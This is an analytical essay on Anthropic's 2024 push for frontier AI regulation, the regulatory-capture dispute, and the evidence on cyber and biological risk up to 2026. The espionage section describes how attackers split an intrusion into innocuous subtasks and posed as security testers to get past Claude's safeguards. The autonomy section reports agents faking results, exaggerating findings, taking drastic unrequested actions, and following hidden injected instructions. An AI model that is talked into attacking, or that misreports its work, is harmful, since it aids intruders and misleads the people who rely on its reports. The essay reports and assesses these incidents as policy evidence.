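Andreessen also objected on principle. In March 2024 he wrote that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips", and a year earlier he had called AI regulation the foundation of "a new totalitarianism". *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument* (Hays, 2024) reports that Amodei replied at a conference in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. He said that a brain is just math too, as is the whole universe, and compared Andreessen's argument to saying "we shouldn't be afraid of Hitler, it's just math".

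Amodei's joke is a good answer to the slogan, because if everything is mathematics, calling AI mathematics doesn't show whether it is dangerous. But Andreessen's point can also be read more practically, as a claim that governments are bad at stopping the spread of things people can copy, and the joke does not address that. Casado, his colleague at a16z, put attempts to "regulate math" on a list of policies that had failed every time, along with backdoors in encryption. He was less absolute than Andreessen, though, because he thought export restrictions on chips had probably done the United States some good.

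At the same conference, Amodei said that current models were "not smart enough" and "not autonomous enough" to pose much serious risk. He expected the public to understand the danger better once AI agents, which act on a person's behalf, came into wider use.

Rohit Krishnan, an essayist who had also opposed SB 1047, disputed the post's argument that because chatbots are general products, a regulator should look at the underlying model and not at each use. He replied that computers are general too, and governments punish fraud and hacking without licensing laptops. He was right that generality alone doesn't justify regulating the model. But his comparison doesn't answer Anthropic's separate argument that frontier models are easy to track because they need so much money and hardware. Being easy to track is a reason to regulate something only if it is dangerous, though, so this disagreement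 also depends on how much uplift the models provide.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, had used the same comparison in *SB 1047 is Amended*, a blog essay published shortly before Newsom's veto. He asked readers to imagine that a law had made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm someone did with a computer, starting in 1984, the year of the first Macintosh. He thought the industry would be worse today with such a law. He wrote that public policy "should react to known facts", and that a warning from a famous scientist such as Geoffrey Hinton was a kind of evidence but not nearly enough.

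Ball wrote before the October post was published, and his position was closer to Anthropic's than Andreessen's was. He granted that if models became dangerous enough, something like SB 1047 would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms", and he promised to change his mind if he saw the evidence, though he did not specify what evidence would be enough. He also called Anthropic's first letter on the bill, which asked for amendments, thoughtful and sensible. As he read them, the amendments would have made a developer liable for a catastrophe if its safety plan was weaker than those of its peers. The October post contains a similar idea, that regulators should compare frameworks and hold the weakest companies to account.

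Ball also objected on practical grounds that the bill demanded compliance with safety standards that did not exist yet. It required developers to give the state their unredacted safety plans, and he pointed out that some testing for biological or nuclear risks involves classified information, so handing over the results might break federal law. This is a problem for a transparency law, but a smaller one for the October proposal, which asked companies to describe their thresholds and safeguards only "at a high level".

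Amodei later conceded part of Ball's case. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so there was a high risk that early laws would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He proposed starting with a transparency law, which would give legislators the facts that Ball wanted policy to wait for.

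Ball's view of what to regulate also developed. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This approach avoids the argument between Anthropic and Krishnan and is close to what Anthropic wanted, since a duty to publish a safety framework falls on a company anyway. Ball remained a sceptic, and said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that his big concern was that society would lock itself into a "suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the world it was trying to avoid.

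### People who wanted more, or something else

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, welcomed the urgency of the post but wished Anthropic had supported SB 1047 more fully. Stefan Schubert, who writes about effective altruism, remarked on how strong the language was. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, preferred liability combined with insurance.

Filan's preference, liability with mandatory insurance, would fill the gap that Anthropic left in its second element, incentives. If developers have to pay for the harm their models cause and insure against it, insurers will want to know how careful each developer is and will charge careless ones more. But a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns or any insurer will cover, and insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base prices on. Published risk evaluations would help them set prices, so the idea works better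 as an addition to Anthropic's transparency rules than as a replacement. Anthropic's August letter had named both liability and insurance.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism was already circulating before the veto. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?*, one commenter was disappointed that Anthropic had stayed fairly quiet and had joined groups that opposed SB 1047. The commenter also thought Anthropic's policy team had asked for almost nothing beyond voluntary commitments and optional evaluations.

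Anthropic answered in the October post that it had been "positive about it overall", but that the bill was imperfect and could not win the support of a critical mass of stakeholders. This defence is slightly awkward because Anthropic was itself a stakeholder, and its own support had come late and with reservations. The company could say that its amendments were meant to win over sceptics, but they did not persuade Ball, who liked the letter and still opposed the bill after the legislature adopted many of the changes.

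Peter Salib, a law professor who is sceptical of most AI regulation, asked in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025) why writers who say that catastrophic risks need targeted laws keep opposing the targeted laws that legislators write. He was mainly defending New York's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier developers, and he named Ball among the critics. They objected that the bill's terms were vague, that the state lacked the resources to enforce it, and that fines would hurt small companies more than large ones. Salib replied that every law has these faults, and that anyone who rejects a decent bill because of them should be able to describe a better one and show that a legislature is likely to pass it. He saw little sign of either, and in June 2025 he expected no federal AI safety law for years.

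Salib's complaint does not quite fit Ball, who in 2024 thought the need for such a law depended on evidence he had not seen. It fits people who agreed with Anthropic that regulation was urgent but wanted to wait for a perfect federal statute. Anthropic avoided that mistake by naming state law as a backstop, though its hesitation over SB 1047 looked a lot like what Salib describes.

### The capture charge returns

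A year later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the same accusation as Andreessen. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

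Sacks was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, described his fear of where AI was heading. Anthropic and the White House had already disagreed over state AI laws. According to Axios' *New AI battle*, the White House had supported a ten-year ban on such laws, which Anthropic called "too blunt", and the company had then endorsed a California bill. Newsom signed that bill, a transparency law called SB 53, two weeks before Sacks's attack.

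Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. In remarks collected in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect startups, could benefit the whole industry. He compared them to the labels on food and medicine, and said he wanted to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that nuclear power had faced. The October post had given no example of hurried rules that turned out badly. Clark offered nuclear power as one a year later, but did not develop it.

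A week after the attack, Amodei published a statement that complained of "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies and agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI's helpful uses should come first. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) described how others joined in. Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, endorsed Sacks. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to make national law through California.

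Most of these people had a financial interest. Hoffman disclosed that his firm had invested in Anthropic, and Musk was a competitor. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* accused Sacks in turn of having a financial interest, as he had made much of his fortune from technology investments and now worked on AI policy for the government. Axios questioned Sacks's interests too, and also whether Anthropic could honestly express fear while raising and spending billions to advance AI. Andreessen had the same conflict of interest, because his firm had invested in OpenAI and xAI by November 2024.

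In March 2026, MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, reported a post in which Sacks, continuing his criticism, said that AI staff from the Biden administration had gone to work for Anthropic. Such moves might explain why the company and the former officials had similar views, but they don't show that either held them for profit. In June, when Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

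In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had told him Amodei had boasted that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast and had by then left his White House post, repeated the charge of regulatory capture. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange.

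Amodei replied on X that the effect of regulation "depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried hard to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Sacks answered that a regulatory agency would make models wait in long queues for approval, while China would accept no such limits. He added that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks's own side thought it "too powerful to centralize".

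Kahn sided with Amodei on this point. He wrote that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they face food safety rules. He admitted that large chains probably find it easier to comply. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but building a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant.

### Who would gain from the rules?

Regulatory capture could mean, among other things, that Anthropic wanted to keep out startups with rules they could not afford. Writing a safety framework and testing a model cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so the burden is heavier for the small company unless it is exempt. The October post did not propose a size threshold, so a founder who read it in 2024 had some reason to worry. It did say that quick tests should spare harmless models further delay, but someone would still have to run those tests.

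The actual bills gave less reason to fear that compliance costs would keep smaller companies out of frontier AI. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Salib points out that very few startups have a computing budget that large. If compliance cost a company $5 million a year, which is only a guess, that would be less than 5% of what it had spent to train its cheapest covered model. Few companies would stop developing frontier models because of an expense that size.

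Startups could still suffer indirectly, because many of them build on open-weight models, which a large developer trains and then lets anyone download and modify. Ball worried that SB 1047 made the original developer answerable for versions modified by other people, which could discourage large companies from releasing such models. Anthropic's post called for rules that neither favour nor disfavour open models except where tests show a difference in risk. Even that neutral principle could put open models at a disadvantage, because anyone can retrain them to remove their safeguards, and fair tests might well show that they are riskier. Since Anthropic sells closed models, this is the most plausible part of the capture charge.

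A law might also have hurt Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic had offered its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as the prototype, so it had already done most of what the law would require, while competitors with no framework would have had to start from scratch. An economist would expect a company in that position to support the law even if it did not believe in the risks.

The other large developers' behaviour counts against the idea of a cartel. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all objected to SB 1047. A passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced in a wiki's entry on *Andreessen Horowitz*, also names Andreessen's firm as the opponent that "everyone talks about". In 2025 Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. If such laws protected incumbents as a group, more incumbents should have wanted them. But the laws could still have favoured Anthropic in particular.

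Anthropic's support for a law modelled on its own policy is therefore weak evidence of its motives, because it could come from either conviction or self-interest. Support for a duty that Anthropic did not yet meet, or one that burdened it more than its rivals, would be better evidence. Its private drafts and letters to legislators would also help, especially any in which it argued for or against exemptions for small companies. So would its willingness to keep its own promises once they became expensive.

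The public evidence on whether Anthropic sought regulatory capture is mixed. Anthropic asked California to remove provisions for enforcement before harm occurred, which reduced its own legal exposure along with everyone else's. Its stance also lost it goodwill in Washington, though Axios noted that it may help the company recruit researchers who care about safety. In 2026 the federal government used its export-control powers against Anthropic. Two policy analysts, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, called this "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. The government's action suggests that Anthropic had not captured its regulator by then, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic had tried.

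Anthropic's October post said that uplift was still small, and Amodei said three weeks later that current models posed little serious risk. A company that was only fear-mongering would have left those statements out.

The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against some rules than others. A power to block releases could keep out poorer companies, which can't wait as long for approval as rich ones, whereas a duty to publish a framework keeps nobody out if the threshold is high enough. Sacks's complaint about queues is therefore a fair objection to what Amodei proposed in June 2026, but a much weaker one to what Anthropic asked for in 2024.

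### After the eighteen months ended

Hardly any commentators seem to have revisited the deadline when it passed. The clearest exception is a small newsletter from Electe, a data analytics company. Its first article, *Anthropic Urges Proactive AI Regulation as Technology Advances*, had summarised the October post. In June 2026 the editor added a note to the article, leaving the original text unchanged. The editor wrote that the window had closed with no unified federal framework in the United States, a patchwork of state laws, and a separate European path under the AI Act.

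The note calls the patchwork of state laws exactly what Anthropic had warned about, but Anthropic had recommended state laws as a fallback and did not treat a patchwork as the danger to avoid. Kahn's August 2026 essay on the dispute between Amodei and Sacks does not mention the eighteen months.

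## Had the risks it described appeared by April 2026?

By 30 April 2026, models could carry out much of a cyberattack on a weakly defended network, and at least one group of attackers had used a model to break into real organisations. The evidence on biological weapons was weaker. Models gave expert-level advice, but in the largest public laboratory trial they helped novices only a little, if at all. Nobody had publicly traced a large-scale cyber or biological disaster to a frontier model.

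Whether models gained a capability, whether somebody misused it, and whether the misuse did great damage are separate questions. Anthropic forecast that frontier models "might pose real risks" in the cyber and CBRN domains within two to three years. A risk can be real before it has hurt anyone, so the forecast could come true without a disaster. It would have failed if models had still added almost nothing to what an attacker could do with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools. When the eighteen months ended, the forecast period still had up to three months left.

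| Domain | Capability | Misuse | Large-scale harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | expert-level advice; a small and uncertain benefit in lab work | no public case of a weapon made with a model's help | none known |
| Cyberattacks | yes, against weakly defended networks | yes, including one disclosed espionage campaign | none known |
| Autonomous behaviour | long tasks with little supervision; some unwanted behaviour in tests | does not apply | none known |

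### Safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025, seven months after the October post, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stronger set of safeguards in its RSP. No earlier Claude model had needed them. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed under the baseline, ASL-2.

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, writing that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require" them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them. Anthropic could not yet rule out that Opus 4 needed them, and in such cases the RSP requires the stronger safeguards. It also wanted to practise running the safeguards before they became necessary, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

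The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of information about CBRN weapons. They are meant to stop long, step-by-step help with making such weapons, not single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would then need a long time to copy them, giving Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

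OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web, runs code and completes tasks for the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rated the system "High" for biological and chemical risk under the company's own safety framework. That rating applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do so. It argued that each new model had improved too little on the last to look alarming, but that the improvements added up and earlier models had already been close to the threshold. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without the extra safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating.

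OpenAI's published tests show why it could not settle the matter. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, every model it tested, including the older GPT-4o, scored above the human average of 40%, and ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. On a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. Seven outside specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the system that did not refuse harmful requests. They rated its knowledge about as highly as a specialist's, but it also made mistakes that could lead a person with some experience to waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The specialists expected it to be most useful to people with laboratory experience, and thought a novice would be dangerous mainly if he was resourceful and persistent.

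Two large developers could therefore no longer rule out that their best models would help a novice make a biological weapon. This is some evidence that the risk had grown, because Anthropic had been able to rule it out for a model released months earlier. But a company can also fail to rule out a risk because its tests are poor, and tests on which even an old model beats the average human do little to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. The evidence is also mostly about biology. OpenAI prioritized biological tests and used them as indicators for chemical weapons too, so its results provide little separate evidence about chemistry.

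### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 came much closer to measuring uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the help a person could get if a company's filters failed.

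The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers widely use as a harmless carrier of genes. Participants received no instructions, so they had to find out what to do and choose the right materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

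Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to count how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference means very little, because the model group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished.

The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. At the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if models had doubled the odds of success. The main result rules out a very large benefit from the models, but it can't show that there was none.

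Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger, at 79.7% to 62.5%. Hong and colleagues also broke the later tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

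After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues combined these results in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with AI by this estimate, with a range from 15% to 52%. The interval includes the possibility that AI makes no difference or even lowers the chance of success. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

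The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People learning to keep cells free of contamination probably gain more from watching someone do it than from reading a description. The models also often gave wrong answers about which DNA pieces and materials to use, and beginners were unlikely to notice. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that they were missing something.

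The results were very different for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.6 to 6.9 times). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

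The groups were small, though. One had ten people without a science background, who answered some questions with models and others without. The other had 47 people with scientific training and programming experience, most of whom did one task each. The comparison with experts was also slightly unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices with models, so the novices were not getting all the help they could have. Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, but only 11% had used Claude Opus 4, so this was a weak test of the ASL-3 classifiers.

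The two experiments used similar models at around the same time. The effect was about fourfold at a desk and perhaps 1.4-fold in a laboratory, as one would expect if novices lacked practical skill more than knowledge. The benchmarks in the October post measured knowledge, where models helped most.

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that uplift was small but growing rapidly. Hong and colleagues' estimate is consistent with uplift being small, but it can't confirm rapid growth because nobody ran a comparable trial on the models of 2024. Nor does it establish how much danger there was at the end of the eighteen months, since the models in the trial were by then at least eight months old and no one had published a similar trial with newer ones. A real attacker would face obstacles that Hong and colleagues left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but could also take longer than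 eight weeks and might get a model's help with those steps.

The biological risk was still unproven in April 2026 by Casado's standard of marginal risk. Zhang and colleagues had shown that models help with the relevant knowledge, but the evidence that they help with making a weapon was an estimate whose uncertainty interval included zero benefit. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited an actual attack as a reason for its precautions.

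### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers had used a frontier model in cyberattacks on real targets by the autumn of 2025. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and disclosed it on 13 November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the country does not support hacking.

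The attackers had built software that divided an intrusion into small technical jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude then explored the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People chose the targets, when to move from exploring to attacking, and which data to take.

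Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. In one example from its report, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. That review determined whether an attack went ahead, so Claude's share of the decisions was much smaller than its share of the time. Claude also exaggerated its findings, and sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

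Several security specialists did not believe the account, or thought it misleading. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attackers and check the story. CyberScoop reported that Beaumont also argued that existing tools could do everything the attackers had done. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, could not believe that attackers got models to cooperate when other users kept running into refusals.

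Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* were less dismissive. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept and thought the operation looked like "a hybrid model", with people directing an AI that coordinated the work. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account was plausible but probably overstated, and still worrying because it meant espionage had become easier. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks themselves were trivial but the AI's largely coordinating them was new.

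Beaumont's complaint about missing evidence is fair, because outsiders have only Anthropic's word for who the attackers were, how many intrusions succeeded and how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic gained publicity from the story, though it had to admit that its product had helped spies break into government agencies. Tentler's doubt is weaker, because the British institute had got past four models' safeguards in 2024 with fairly simple tricks, comparable to falsely claiming to be a security tester.

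The argument about autonomy also makes little difference to the forecast, because the campaign fits Anthropic's 2024 prediction about models that plan over many steps whether Claude did 50% of the work or 90%. Ajao and Mitrokotsa disputed how independent the model was, but both accepted that attackers had used it, which is reasonably good evidence of misuse. How much the attackers gained over a team with conventional tools is unknown, because neither Anthropic nor its critics could compare the campaign with the same one run without a model.

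### Claude Mythos Preview

The best evidence on capability arrived just before the eighteen months ended. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but gave access only to a limited group of partners, including Amazon Web Services, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It kept the model off general sale because Mythos was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted software makers to have time to fix them before similar models became common.

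With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time published a model card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) without also selling the model. The card was 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction.

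Anthropic's claim that its own model was too dangerous to sell invites suspicion, so it matters that a government body also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, describes a test on a simulated company network. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true rate of complete success could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but even at 7%, an attacker with enough computing time could keep trying.

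Mythos also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks, which are isolated challenges of a kind that no model could complete before April 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI found that neither ChatGPT agent nor its other models could break through a simulated online shop's network without being given part of the solution. The two simulated networks are different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the change over nine months is large.

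The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute had also given Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In a second simulation, built around industrial control technology, Mythos got stuck on the ordinary office systems and failed.

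There were two main grounds for scepticism. The first was that Mythos was close to the existing trend, and its lead over competitors was small and brief. It was not far ahead of other recent models on isolated tasks, and its clear advantage was in linking many steps together. The AI Security Institute itself called it a "step up" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. In May 2026, after the eighteen months had ended, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, while a newer version of Mythos completed it in six and solved the second simulation in three.

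This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but it doesn't undermine the 2024 warning, which was based on extrapolating a trend. If a model on that trend can take over a small company's network, Anthropic was roughly right about where the trend was heading.

The other ground for doubt was Anthropic's commercial interest. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, published by the security business of Airbus, urged companies to look past the marketing and consider the operational burdens of such a tool. Jowers's employer works in security and has its own commercial interest, but the advice is sensible for claims that only Anthropic could verify in April, such as the thousands of flaws. It applies less to the British institute's results, because the institute designed and ran the tests and published the limitations.

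These results also come closer to Casado's standard than anything Anthropic had in 2024. The institute measured an attack from beginning to end, rather than related skills as the 2024 benchmarks did, and compared it with the time a skilled person would need. Criminals who can't hire such a person could get at least some of the same work from a model. The institute did not test how much an unskilled attacker would gain in practice, and the biology trials are a reason not to assume that a capable model makes its user equally capable. But the gap between what the model can do and what its user can do is probably smaller in cyber, because the model can act on the network itself and the user doesn't need laboratory skills.

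### Autonomous behaviour

The October post mentions accidental or autonomous behaviour in a single clause, with no evidence or examples. Anthropic's forecast covered only cyber and CBRN risks, so there is no precise prediction about accidental or autonomous behaviour to check.

By April 2026 models could work for longer without supervision, as the espionage campaign and the British tests both show. But in each case people had told the model to attack. In 2024 Anthropic mentioned a different danger, that a system might do damage nobody asked for.

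The evidence for that danger came mostly from tests, and most of it was minor. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it reported "high-agency" actions, in which the model takes drastic steps on its own initiative. These were uncommon but more frequent than in earlier models, according to RTTNews, and Anthropic did not consider them a new risk. Testers from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, asked ChatGPT agent to use a biological design program that it could not install. The agent wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. Claude failed in a similar way in the espionage campaign when it invented passwords, though that failure hindered the attackers.

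Third parties can also manipulate agents by hiding instructions in web pages. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent resisted 95% of the irrelevant instructions it met in its visual browser. It resisted only 67% of hidden instructions to fetch private data, while an earlier OpenAI system had resisted 75%. These figures do not include OpenAI's further defences around the model, but failing one time in three would still be serious in a system with access to a person's email.

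These incidents show that developers could not fully predict or control what their agents did, which is a precondition for the danger Anthropic warned about. None was a catastrophe, or even an early version of one. More serious incidents became public only in the summer of 2026.

### Large-scale harm

SB 1047's definition of critical harm is a useful measure of catastrophe, and by 30 April 2026 nobody had publicly traced harm on that scale to a frontier model. Anthropic gave no figure for the damage from the espionage campaign, but the theft of secrets from a handful of organisations, though serious for them, is far less severe than mass casualties.

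The press's countdown to catastrophe was therefore wrong. It is harder to say whether Anthropic was too worried. The risk may have been small, or it may have been substantial but attackers were slow to adopt new tools, or safeguards such as the ASL-3 classifiers stopped some of them. Public evidence doesn't distinguish well between these explanations, because Anthropic could see only how people used its own models, and organisations seldom announce that spies have stolen their secrets.

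In his June 2026 essay, Amodei connected this difficulty with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma explains why someone might want rules before harm appears, but it applies to every new technology, including those that turn out to be harmless. By April 2026, Anthropic no longer had to rely on it to make its case about cyberattacks, because lawmakers could look at a disclosed campaign and an independent test. Lawmakers still had to make decisions about biological weapons largely on the basis of risks that nobody could rule out.

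## What had the US federal government done by April 2026?

On 30 April 2026 the United States had no federal statute on the safety of frontier models, and no federal law required developers to publish a safety framework, test models for dangerous abilities or disclose the results. Developers had fewer obligations to the federal government than when Anthropic published its warning, because the main one then in force lapsed within three months. Congress had not overridden state law, although the White House and some members of Congress had been trying to for about a year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, still describes a federal law as a goal.

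### The reporting duty lapses

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 81 days after Anthropic's post. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) withdrew it along with 77 other executive actions, including orders on climate change, diversity and COVID-19. Companies above the order's computing thresholds no longer had to report their training runs, security measures or red-teaming results to the government. The order had not given the government power to block a release.

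Three days later Trump signed a second order, which people often mistake for the one that revoked Biden's. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy, and write an action plan within 180 days.

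The Commerce Department withdrew another binding rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Biden administration had issued the rule in its last week, and it mostly limited exports of advanced chips. It also restricted exports of model weights for the first time, for models above a computing threshold, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. As an export control, it would have done nothing about misuse within the United States, but it was one of very few federal rules aimed specifically at frontier models.

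### A new tone, and a new name for the institute

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's attitude at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he wanted to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety", the subject of an earlier summit. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He also suggested that AI companies that ask for regulation may be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Sacks made the same charge against Anthropic eight months later.

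In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which had been testing frontier models by agreement with their developers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The change affected the institute's emphasis more than its work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that censorship and regulations had been used "under the guise of national security" and that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* points out that CAISI has no power to issue regulations either.

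### The moratorium

Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the president's tax and spending bill. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

The moratorium would have blocked state laws without setting a federal safety standard, so frontier developers could have gone a decade without specific rules at either level. The vote showed that almost no senator was prepared to defend that ban on that day, but it is little evidence of how many wanted a law on frontier models. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who helped defeat the moratorium, later wrote a bill that was largely about children, artists and political bias.

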